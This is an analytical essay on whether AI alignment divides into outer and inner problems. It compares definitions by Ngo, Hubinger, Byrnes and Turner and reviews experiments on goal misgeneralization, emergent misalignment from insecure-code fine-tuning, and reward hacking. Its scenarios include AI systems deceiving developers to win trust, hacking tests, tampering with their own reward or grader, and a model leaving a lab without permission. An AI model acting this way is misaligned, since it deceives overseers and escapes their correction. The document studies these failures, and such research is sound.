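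The stricter standard therefore moves deception, and the work of detecting it, from the inner problem to the outer one. Inspecting a model's internal reasoning for signs of deception would normally count as inner alignment work, but under this standard it would help build the feedback process. Two laboratories using different standards could run identical research programmes and disagree about how much of the work was outer alignment.

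Mixed cases remain difficult because the definition doesn't specify how many mistakes make a failure outer. If the programmers had wrongly approved three pull requests out of 100,000, the feedback would have been imperfect, but those three mistakes might have had nothing to do with the farms.

### Classification by main cause

Ngo's next version classifies mixed cases by whether incorrect training rewards or inductive biases were the primary cause. Since both contribute to everything a model does, he suggests measuring how much the developers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. The failure was outer if correcting 50 ratings out of 100,000 would have prevented the farms, and inner if changing half the ratings would have made no difference.

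In the second pull-request scenario, changing the rewards might not help much, because a system that wants the programmers' trust has a reason to behave well whatever they reward. Ngo mentions speculative proposals for rewards that depend on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If those proposals work, developers could penalize the deception directly, and more failures would count as outer. He considers this an advantage of his definition because turning an inner failure into a more visible outer one is a step towards fixing it. But it also means the boundary between inner and outer failures moves as training methods improve.

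The same measure can also apply to systems that keep learning after deployment. If new rewards can quickly change a system's goals, Ngo attributes a bad outcome mainly to the rewards it received during deployment. If new rewards change its goals only slowly, he attributes the outcome to the original rewards or the inductive biases. He treats the speed of change as a spectrum and sets no boundary between goals that take 10 updates to change and goals that take 100,000.

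This definition can make measurements of coupling circular. Under it, a failure is outer if a small change in rewards would have had a large effect on what the model learned, and inner if even a large change would have had little effect. A researcher who sorted failures this way and then found that changing rewards had little effect on inner failures would have learned nothing new, because the definition guarantees that result.

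| Definition | The system builds farms | It was also planning them during training |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives, if the design objective is the quality of changes | Inner | Inner |
| Objectives, if the design objective is getting changes merged | Outer | Outer |
| Feedback, judged by outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Feedback, judged by outputs and reasons | Undecided | Outer |
| Main cause | Depends on how easily other rewards would have prevented it | Probably inner, unless rewards can depend on activations |

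Only the last definition is compatible with the majority's answers in the quiz, and only if the system in the first scenario was not planning anything during training.

### Judging an objective by its best policies

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective function as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if humans would find the best policy for its goal acceptable. This definition of outer alignment does not refer to any particular failure. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) frames outer alignment as the question of whether developers would like a model that was trying to optimize the objective.

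Infinite data here includes everything the model will encounter in training and deployment. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for stepping into lava, but no training level contains lava. The reward function passes the feedback test because all the feedback it gave in training was good, but it fails Hubinger's test because an optimal agent would seek out lava wherever it existed.

The lava example also shows how a division of the problem can miss a failure. Suppose one team checks that the reward was right on the training levels, and another checks that the agent pursues the reward in new levels. Both checks would pass even if the agent walks into lava for its 100 points, because neither team checks whether the reward is right in the new levels. Hubinger's definition closes this gap by requiring the objective to be right in every situation.

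But this definition is very demanding. For any model that is optimal on some loss function, we can imagine a copy that gives the same outputs but first hacks the computer it runs on. If the loss depends only on the outputs, the copy is also optimal, so no such loss function meets the definition. We can fix the definition by counting every channel through which the model affects the world as an output. But the objective must then score effects that ordinary training losses never measure, and it may not be well defined for all of them.

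Because the definition refers only to optimal models, the choice of architecture, optimizer or training set cannot change whether an objective meets it. The coupling from the inner problem to the outer one, p in the earlier notation, is therefore zero by definition.

There is some practical reason to study objectives separately like this. Researchers kept training image classifiers on much the same objective when residual networks, which let signals skip over layers, replaced plainer designs, so work on an objective can outlast the architecture it was meant for. But classifying images needs only correct labels, so the example gives little reason to expect the same of an objective meant to capture what people want from a general system.

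### Scoring whole policies

A related proposal drops the requirement that the model adopt the objective as its own goal. Let J(π) be a score for a complete policy π, covering everything it would do, even in rare situations. The first problem is to find a J for which

max J − J(π) < ε implies that π is safe,

where max J is the best score any policy could get. The second problem is to find a policy that scores within ε of that maximum. Solving both is enough for safety, whatever goals the policy contains.

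Inner alignment in the usual sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A detailed computer simulation of a decent person's mind would have many goals other than J and might still be safe. A model whose goal was J could cause a disaster through incompetence. Deception does not need a separate category, because a policy that behaves well until it can seize power behaves badly in some situations, and J counts those.

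To count them, J needs a world model to predict what a policy would do. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that model, and the model's probability for every event under this policy is within one percentage point of the real probability. The real chance of catastrophe is then at most 1.1 percent.

The bound applies only to the policy that training finds. A policy that can distinguish the world model from reality could behave well in one and badly in the other, with a difference of far more than a percentage point. Whether J is good enough would then depend on which policies the search can reach. The first problem is independent of the second only if the world model is accurate for all of those policies, or if J accounts for the inaccuracy.

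### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes defines outer and inner alignment for a particular kind of reinforcement learning agent. Designers write a reward function, and the agent learns a value function that estimates how much reward a plan will bring, which it uses to choose plans. Outer alignment means that the reward function matches the designers' intentions. Inner alignment means that the value function matches the reward function.

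The two functions can disagree in people too, if human brains work this way. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who avoids an addictive drug for fear of getting addicted. Taking the drug would produce a strong reward, but the person's learned values count against the plan, so they don't take it and never get the reward. Most people would call that a good outcome, but a programmer who wrote the reward function would say the agent had failed to pursue what the function rewards.

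Byrnes thinks the division fits when rewards are "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on actions and the state of the world. Training can then go wrong in two clear ways. The agent can earn rewards for doing the wrong thing, or for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. A better reward function can correct the first problem. But if the function already rewards exactly the right behaviour, replacing it with another behaviour-based function can't correct the second problem and could make the behaviour worse.

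A reward that depends on the agent's thoughts can act on its reasons directly. For example, an interpretability system, which is meant to read what a network is computing, could penalize a plan because the agent intends to deceive someone. Byrnes concludes that the outer/inner distinction then becomes a less useful abstraction. The same change made deception an outer failure when good feedback included good reasons.

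Almost every reward function in use today is behaviour-based, so the condition holds for most current practice. Byrnes does not expect it to hold for safe systems in future, because he believes behaviour-based rewards would lead to severe misalignment in brain-like AGI, a type of general AI that nobody has built yet. If he is right, the division would fail in the systems that had a chance of being aligned.

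A further problem arises even with behaviour-based rewards if an agent can tamper with its own reward function and set its reward as high as possible, which researchers call wireheading. A value function that predicted rewards perfectly would assign this plan a very high value, and the agent would carry it out. If the value function assigned the plan too low a value, the agent might leave its reward function alone, but the error would count as inner misalignment. Byrnes would prevent the learning update that makes the plan attractive, even though the update improves inner alignment as he defines it.

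The best degree of inner alignment therefore depends on the reward function. A more accurate value function is better if nobody can tamper with the reward and it captures what the designers want, but it can make the agent more dangerous if the reward has exploitable flaws. An interaction like this would upset a plan to improve the two halves in parallel, although the argument doesn't show how often it would matter in practice.

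### Dividing the training setup

If the division is made for teams of engineers, each subproblem might also have to involve only a few components of the training setup, ideally just one. For example, outer alignment would depend only on the objective, and inner alignment only on the architecture, initial parameters and training algorithm. Each team could then change its own components without disturbing the other's work. This is close to Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, with components of a training setup in place of cubicles.

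The table below applies the criterion to two of the definitions. "Yes" means that changing the component can change whether a developer has solved the problem.

| Component | Outer, by optimal policies | Inner, by optimal policies | Outer, by training feedback | Inner, by training feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback source | Yes, if it defines the objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
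| Architecture | No | Yes | Through the outputs judged | Yes |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Through the outputs judged | Yes |

Under Hubinger's definition, the objective is a component of both the outer and inner problems, and so is the feedback source if human judgments define the objective. Changing either one changes both what the model should pursue and the scores that shape what it learns. The data, architecture and optimizer are components of the inner problem only, so the outer problem's components are a subset of the inner problem's.

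This pattern matches the one-sided matrices of Ando and Fisher and suits working in a fixed order. A developer could settle the objective and feedback source first, then vary the data, architecture and optimizer until the model pursued the objective. This works only if some choice of those three components gives a good result with the objective already chosen.

Under the feedback definition, the objective, data and feedback source all appear in both the outer and inner columns. The data belong in the outer column because they determine which cases the raters judge, and adding difficult cases can turn good feedback into bad. In reinforcement learning, the architecture and optimizer can also affect the outer problem, because the raters score the model's own outputs and a more capable model may produce outputs that are harder to judge. If it does, the outer and inner problems each depend on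 the other.

The number of shared components doesn't measure how strong their effects are. One shared component could make the two problems nearly inseparable, while five could each have a negligible effect on one of the problems. The table can help identify where to look for coupling, but measuring it requires experiments.

Demski grants that a division with few shared components would be better, but argues in *Refactoring alignment attempt 2* that splitting up a problem can help even when the solutions don't fit together. One example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Its inventor first found systems that each had one desirable property, then systems with several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no separate parts that correspond to the original subproblems. Similarly,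 a technique for making a model's goals generalize well could give other researchers ideas even if it clashed with every known way of specifying an objective.

That is a good reason to let researchers specialize, but it is little help to a developer who needs to combine two finished solutions by a deadline. In logical induction, someone still had to find a single method that met all the requirements.

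### When two errors cancel

It is possible for an AI system to be aligned even though neither half of the problem has been solved. Put the designers' intention, the training objective and the model's goal on a line, at positions g, o and m. The outer gap is o − g and the inner gap is m − o. Adding them gives

(o − g) + (m − o) = m − g,

and only this total has to be small for the model to do what the designers want. If the outer gap is 3 and the inner gap is −3, the model's goal is exactly right.

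Solving only one problem would then make things worse. If a team corrects the objective and the inner gap stays at −3, the model's goal ends up 3 units from the intention. Real goals don't lie on a line, but the arithmetic shows why closing each gap is only one strategy. Turner makes a related objection in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, comparing a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. The weakness of relying on two errors to cancel is that the developer must know both well, and they could stop cancelling in a new situation.

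Another argument is that a complete solution to either problem would include much of the other. To choose an objective that reliably produces a good model, developers have to consider how the model will generalize beyond the training data. To make a model that reliably does what they meant, they need it to respond to what the training was meant to convey as well as to the literal scores. This argument sets the standard for solving each problem so high that meeting it would require solving most of alignment, so it is less convincing when the standards are modest. For example, a team working on outer alignment that promises only correct scores on the training data does not need a theory of generalization.

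A trained system also doesn't have to contain separate pieces for outer and inner alignment. The same interpretability tool might help raters give better feedback and reveal a goal the model learned by mistake. Byrnes regards interpretability as a way to connect the designers' intentions directly to the model's goals, and recommends looking for more methods like it. Such methods would not fit a plan that required each team to deliver a separate component, although people could still start with outer alignment as an easier problem.

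### Independence by definition and in practice

The discussion under *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* includes a definition of outer alignment that depends on the model. A reward process is outer aligned for a particular AI if the results would be good enough when that AI maximizes the reward as well as it can. This standard is much easier to meet than Hubinger's because the reward process does not have to withstand an optimizer of unlimited ability. Developers can also use the AI itself to help with oversight. For instance, they might build a system that tells the human overseer everything this AI knows, even if the system would fail with a more knowledgeable AI.

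The drawback is that changing the model can undo the solution. If the inner team switches to a more capable architecture, the outer team must check whether the reward process is still adequate. Hubinger's stricter standard avoids this, because an objective that meets it does so for every model. A developer must therefore choose between an outer problem that is independent of the inner one but perhaps impossible to solve, and an easier one that has to be solved again as models change.

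The same discussion distinguishes inner misalignment as a threat from inner alignment as part of a plan. AI control uses monitoring and restrictions to prevent harm from a model that may be misaligned, so it addresses the threat without solving inner alignment. A developer who relies on control could separate inner and outer alignment in practice, however they are defined, by making inner alignment less urgent.

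Suppose a developer trains a model, finds that it exploits the reward, then revises the reward and trains again, and that this happens six times. Under Hubinger's definition, all six rejected rewards were wrong from the start, and training only revealed it. Under the definition tied to a particular model, some of those rewards might have been adequate for a weaker one. Either way, the developer has done seven training runs. Defining inner and outer alignment as independent avoids none of these runs unless someone can recognize a good objective without training a model on it.

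The feedback definition with a fixed standard is the most convenient for experiments. An investigator can check the scores on the training data, hold them constant, and then test the model in new situations. The standard has to stay the same between experiments. Adding the model's reasons to it would move deception across the boundary between inner and outer alignment, which could change the measured coupling even if the models stayed the same. Judging only outputs keeps the two measurements separate and leaves open whether the choices that produce good scores also affect what the model learns from them.

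## How the choice of training data affects both problems

A reward function may cover every possible situation, but it can change a model only through the situations that training samples. Let d(s) be the share of training that a model spends in situation s, and R(s) the average reward it earns there. Training increases the sum

d(s₁)R(s₁) + d(s₂)R(s₂) + …,

so a situation with a share of zero drops out, together with any reward the developers wrote for it. That is why the million-point penalty for building farms had no effect. The penalty could matter if the system read about it, since language models learn from text as well as from scores, but the score itself does nothing.

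The model still has to act in situations missing from the training data, using parameters that training adjusted in other situations. The choice of data determines which part of the written objective the model can learn from and which goals earn the same score in training. Inductive bias then determines which of those goals the model learns. Selecting part of the objective seems to be outer alignment work, and ruling out rival goals seems to be inner alignment work, so the choice of data may be a shared training choice. Whether it is shared in practice depends on whether changing the data also changes how well the feedback matches what the designers want.

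### Games with a correct reward

The coin agent described earlier earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, but it learned to run to the right. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the same reward, changing only how often the coin appeared in a random place. Placing it randomly in 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin in test levels, where its position was always random. Placing it randomly in more of the training levels improved this further.

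Those few levels hardly changed the reward for running right. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end still got 59.13 percent of randomly placed coins, though it did not seek them out. A baseline agent got 55.50 percent. At the baseline rate, an agent that ignores the coin misses 44.5 percent of the coins in 2 percent of the levels, which lowers its average reward by about 0.09 points out of 10. The training data therefore determined which of two goals the agent learned, even though their training rewards differed by less than 1 percent.

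A little variety in the training data is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then trained with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

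When the training data fit two goals equally well, inductive bias alone determines which one a model learns. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, although nothing in its reward favoured colour over shape.

Shah and colleagues changed a learned goal by altering only the length of training episodes. Their agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. An agent trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, which left it with fewer apples. An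 agent trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to one trained in 200-step episodes.

The agent maximizes its total reward over the episode, so the length of an episode is arguably part of the objective. But the shorter objective does not explain why the agent collects shields once the monsters are gone, because an agent that maximized its reward over 25 steps would also pick apples at that point.

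The data can also depend on what a model has already learned. In another of Shah and colleagues' grids, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience did not distinguish sustainable chopping from chopping as fast as possible. It then became skilled, cut down all the trees in most copies of the grid, and learned to chop sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. The reward function never changed, but the agent's behaviour changed which part of it the agent learned from. A fixed training set would prevent this kind of feedback.

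New data can change an agent's goal even without reward information. *CoinRun* describes a second agent, trained with an algorithm called ACE, that continued learning in levels with randomly placed coins. It received no reward information in those levels but still generalized correctly.

In all of these games, the feedback was correct before and after the researchers changed the data. Under the feedback definition, they therefore changed the inner problem but not the outer one. The failures in these games were failures of generalization that different data could fix, and they give no evidence that a single training choice affects both problems. The two problems were easy to separate because a program awards the points wherever the coin is.

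### Insecure code with and without a good reason

Language models often learn without such a program. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on pairs of prompts and answers, and it learns to imitate the answers. The pairs are both the training data and the standard of good behaviour.

Betley and colleagues (2025) used this method when they discovered emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). The rate of misaligned answers was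 20 percent on eight questions that the original team selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6 percent on 48 questions registered in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets, one of which contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code as the original dataset, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Training on either control dataset did not make the model broadly misaligned.

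The educational control is the more informative one here because the model imitates exactly the same code and only the requests differ. The requests affect both whether the code is what the user wanted and what a model could infer from it about the assistant that wrote it. Betley and colleagues hypothesized that the educational data were harmless because a model could explain the answers without assuming bad intentions. Changing the requests turned bad feedback into good feedback and also prevented most of the broad misbehaviour, so the wording of the requests is a training choice that affects both problems.

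The effect of insecure code also depends on the request. On the eight selected questions, insecure code raised the rate from about 0 to 20 percent, and educational requests brought it back to about 0. If the two effects were additive, secure code with educational requests would produce an impossible rate of minus 20 percent. But this is an interaction between two features of one dataset, and the request matters partly because it determines whether the code is a mistake. To show that an outer fix and an inner fix interact, an experiment would have to change how the model generalizes without changing whether the feedback is correct.

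Later tests suggest that the educational requests hid some of the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the educational data. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 percent when the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The result varies between models, as GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent with the same note. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the educational data still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

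Differences between models trained on the insecure dataset and those trained on the secure control could come partly from the requests. Dubiński and colleagues describe the two sets of requests as the same, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the datasets share less than 5 percent of their prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) avoids this problem by generating both correct and insecure answers to the original 6,000 requests, and it reproduces the effect in GPT-4o.

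### Other models, other domains and other formats

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models with up to 671 billion parameters. They used 240 new prompts to compare each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one.

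All of these models received the same flawed answers, so the outer error was the same, but its effect on generalization differed greatly. In the runs that ended in broad misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared.

Misaligned answers may be rare in open models only when the training data is insecure code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model, gave aligned answers more than 95 percent of the time at first, but gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training advice, generally produced the most misaligned answers, so some of the increase might come from the model simply learning to give bad advice. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models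 Share a Circuit?* (2026) used only questions from outside the training domain and still found misalignment rates of 26.8 percent after medical training, 34.5 percent after financial training and 27.3 percent after sports training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content of several datasets and changed only the format. For example, they rewrote conversations containing bad medical advice as Python functions that returned the same advice. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. The mistakes were essentially the same in both versions, so this comparison gives better evidence than the educational control does that the choice of data can affect generalization separately from the correctness of the feedback.

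Li and colleagues also found that they could partly predict where the misbehaviour would spread. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt lay from the average representation of the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. One team could use such a distance as the summary that Simon's theory requires, to anticipate the effect of another team's data without studying every example. This summary would be coarse, because the distance did not predict how the answers changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or added random tokens to them.

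Adding good data does not reliably prevent the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on the standard test. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3 percent were misaligned with a mixture containing only 20 percent insecure code.

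Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels was enough to redirect the coin agent, yet a much larger share of harmless conversation failed. A likely reason is that a level with a moved coin differs from the other levels only in the feature that separates the two goals, whereas an ordinary conversation differs from a coding task in many ways. A model can fit both the conversations and the code by misbehaving only in contexts that resemble the code.

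Another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which all the fish dishes, and no others, contained poisonous ingredients. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 8.7 percent of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. The training data contained no harmless fish recipes, and including some might have had the same effect as moving the coin.

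### Correct answers that increased cheating

In the insecure-code experiments, the broad misbehaviour followed training on bad answers. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which every final answer in the training data was good. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by hacking, which meant writing code that treated that test as a special case.

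In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it hacked 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, removed the hacks and checked the remaining solutions by hand, which left 146 training examples. Then they deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before. A copy trained on honest solutions with the instruction still in place hacked less.

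The researchers also trained on hacks alone, which gives four combinations.

| Answers used in training | Instruction kept | Instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Only honest solutions | Less hacking than before training | Nearly as much as from hacks with the instruction kept |
| Only hacks | High | Highest |

This design could reveal an interaction, but the order of the results is not enough to establish one. Suppose the rates were 10 and 30 percent in the top row and 32 and 52 percent in the bottom row. These invented numbers fit the order in the table, but replacing hacks with honest solutions lowers the rate by 22 points in both columns, so there is no interaction. Determining whether the effect of honest solutions depends on the prompts would require comparing the sizes of the differences.

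The experiment does show that correct answers alone do not determine what a model learns. Every solution in the training examples was honest, but the examples also contained the model's reasoning, and 32 percent of the reasoning passages stated an intention to pass the tests. The result counts as a failure of generalization if the examples are judged by their outputs alone, and as an outer failure if the reasons are judged too. The researchers lean towards the second reading and conclude that developers might need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

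Among other models, the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Whether a dataset helps can therefore depend on the model's existing behavior, so it is risky to approve a dataset once and reuse it.

The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Nobody trained the models on the solutions without the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the effect the reasoning caused. A reader commenting on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* also questions the claim that the training and test conditions were identical, since the researchers filtered out hacks only in training. The researchers think the mechanism they studied is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack their rewards.

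### Assigning the data to one side by definition

A defender of the division could reply that data choice seems to belong to both problems only because nobody has properly assigned it to one. Hubinger's 2020 definition makes it entirely an inner alignment problem, because the objective has to be right in every situation, whether or not training samples it. This works well for the coin game, where a developer can finish the reward function first and then look for levels that teach the right goal, without reconsidering what to reward.

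It works less well when the objective itself comes from data. The insecure-code dataset assigns no score to an answer about history or medicine, so there is no complete objective to inspect before choosing the examples. Learned reward models raise a similar difficulty. *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* considers designers who have a perfect reward signal that is impractical to use throughout training. They train a reward model on a sample of it, but the model is wrong in some situations outside the sample. An agent could then exploit those errors even though the original signal was perfect.

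Experiments support part of this argument. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one reward model as the ground truth and trains others to imitate its preferences. Reward hacking was more apparent when these other models had less training data. The amount of data affected the quality of the objective itself, so the outer team could not finish its work if all data were assigned to the inner problem.

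The opposite definition treats the training set as part of the specification. The coin agent's failure then counts as an outer failure, because the levels never specified that the coin mattered more than the wall. But the outer team would have to know how much variety is enough, and that depends on the learner and the task. In the coin game, variety in 2 percent of levels made a large difference, while the maze agent relied on location until the cheese had moved over a wide region. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code made DeepSeek-V3.1 broadly misaligned but had no consistent effect on most of the other open models. The outer team would therefore have to recheck its specification for each new model, so the two problems would still depend on each other.

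*Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) proposes training models on a wider range of decisions and contexts, including cases where a user argues that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. A footnote describes this as using the selection of training data for inner alignment as well as outer alignment. The post reports no experiments, and warns that training a model to reach particular conclusions about its goals could backfire if those conclusions conflict with the rest of its training.

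Designers also have to supply a correct answer for each new kind of decision. In one of the proposed cases, an AI must decide whether to influence people so that the world runs in ways almost everyone would prefer, and designers may disagree about what it should do. Suppose people mislabel 1 percent of ordinary cases and 20 percent of unusual ones. If unusual cases replace a tenth of the training set, the overall error rate rises from 1 percent to 2.9 percent. The broader data would rule out more unintended goals but contain almost three times as many mistakes for the model to learn from.

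## How reward design affects both problems

The training data determine which situations a model learns from, and the reward determines how the model changes in them. Designers usually think of a reward as a description of what they want, but it is also a number in the formula that updates the network. Training on a reward that describes the goal well may still produce a model that pursues the wrong one.

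### What a reward does to a network

A common method for training language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same problem several times. It scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score. Leaving out a rescaling step, each answer then changes the parameters in proportion to

(reward − group average) × ∇ log π(answer),

where π(answer) is the probability the model gave to that answer, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

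Suppose a model attempts a coding problem four times. Three honest attempts fail the tests and score 0, while the fourth passes by cheating and scores 1. Each attempt's weight is its score minus the average of 0.25, so the cheating attempt gets 0.75 and each honest attempt gets −0.25. The update strengthens the computations that produced the cheating answer. These might include recognizing a weak test, aiming to pass by any means, or just recalling a line of code. Other behaviour that relies on the same computations also becomes more likely, including in situations that never came up in training. If all four attempts cheat and score 1, every weight is zero and the model stops changing.

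A behaviour gets the same score whatever the model's reasons for it. Two reward functions can therefore give the same behaviour the highest score and still strengthen different computations as the model learns it.

### Two rewards with the same best policy

Reward shaping, the practice that sent the racing boat in circles, is a simple case. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The designers give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

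F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up these extras along a path, the potential gained on entering each situation cancels against the potential lost on leaving it. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. With γ = 1, a boat that returned to where it started would gain nothing from shaping rewards of this kind.

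Suppose an agent earns 10 points for opening a door, but must first fetch a key. The designers set the potential to 4 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. Fetching the key now earns 4 points and opening the door, which uses up the key, earns 6, so the total is still 10. An agent that fetches the key but never opens the door loses the 4 points when the episode ends, so it finishes with 0, as it would have without shaping.

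A learner that could predict future rewards perfectly would make the same updates with or without shaping. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward it expects after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) the average of Q over the actions it might take. Shaping lowers both by Φ(s), so Q − V, which sets the weight of the update, doesn't change. But real learners start with poor predictions. Until the agent has opened a door, it learns nothing from the unshaped reward, while the shaped reward immediately strengthens key-fetching. The later loss of 4 points offsets this only once the agent has learned to expect it.

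An agent trained with the shaped reward might therefore come to value keys for their own sake and keep collecting them in levels with more keys than doors. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar without any bonus for keys. Their agents learned to open chests in levels where keys were scarce, then collected more keys than they could use when keys were plentiful. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. Whether shaping leaves an unwanted goal behind depends on the learning algorithm, the length of training and the model's inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

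### Turner's argument against a perfect objective

In the 2022 post *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that designers should choose rewards for their effect on learning. Turner criticizes a three-step plan in which designers write a loss function that captures what they want very accurately, train a model on it, and get the model to care only about doing well on it. Turner thinks the first and third steps are each harder than alignment needs to be, and that the second wrongly assumes the loss function has to express the goal.

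Turner begins with a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. A model that had fully adopted this objective would aim for high estimates rather than diamonds, and would produce diamonds only if no other plan got a higher estimate. Because there are so many possible plans, he is 95 percent confident that any such grader would give high scores to some that have nothing to do with its purpose. The designers would then need a grader that could hold up while a model smarter than they are searched for its mistakes. He compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside.

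Nobody has managed to write a safe objective even for making diamonds or for duplicating one strawberry and doing nothing else. Turner infers that the difficulty comes from requiring a grader that is safe to maximize, since these simple goals should have been much easier if the problem were the complexity of human values. A capable agent could also wirehead by tampering with the grader. A penalty for tampering would not necessarily stop it, because the high scores it gave itself afterwards could outweigh the penalty.

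Turner proposes instead treating the loss function as a tool for shaping the network. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, he gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may first give the dog a treat for lifting its front paws slightly, which the trainer values only as a step toward standing. Turner also doubts that the scores given late in training matter much, since a superintelligent model could turn off its own learning or set its own score. He would concentrate on early and middle training, when the model's values are forming and people can supervise it more easily.

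Turner argues against the third step, exact adoption of the objective, mainly from the example of people, who don't simply pursue whatever their brains reward. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that earlier rewards helped to form, not seeking more reward. In the standard terms, those values are inner alignment failures. Turner concludes that trying to eliminate all such failures would rule out the only process known to have produced human values. He guesses that this is about one bit of evidence against the outer/inner approach, enough to double the odds against it. He also thinks that a model could have many values, and that things could go well if it cared enough about people, even if it also cared about other things.

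One of his examples shows how a reward can correctly penalize an action and still do harm. In the example, a model already cares about people, and its developers use adversarial training, which searches for situations where the model misbehaves and penalizes the misbehavior. The search finds a case in which the model believes that someone outside the laboratory will die before it can get permission to leave. The model leaves without permission and gets the penalty. It did break the rule, but the update also weakens the computations that made it try to save someone. To know whether the penalty was a good idea, the designers would have to know why the model left.

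### Replies, and what they leave standing

Paul Christiano, whose description of a two-step alignment plan prompted the post, clarified that the reward only has to match human preferences in situations the agent can reach, and only well enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. This is a much weaker requirement than having the reward hold up under every conceivable plan, but it becomes harder to meet as models improve, because a more capable agent can reach more situations and make better predictions.

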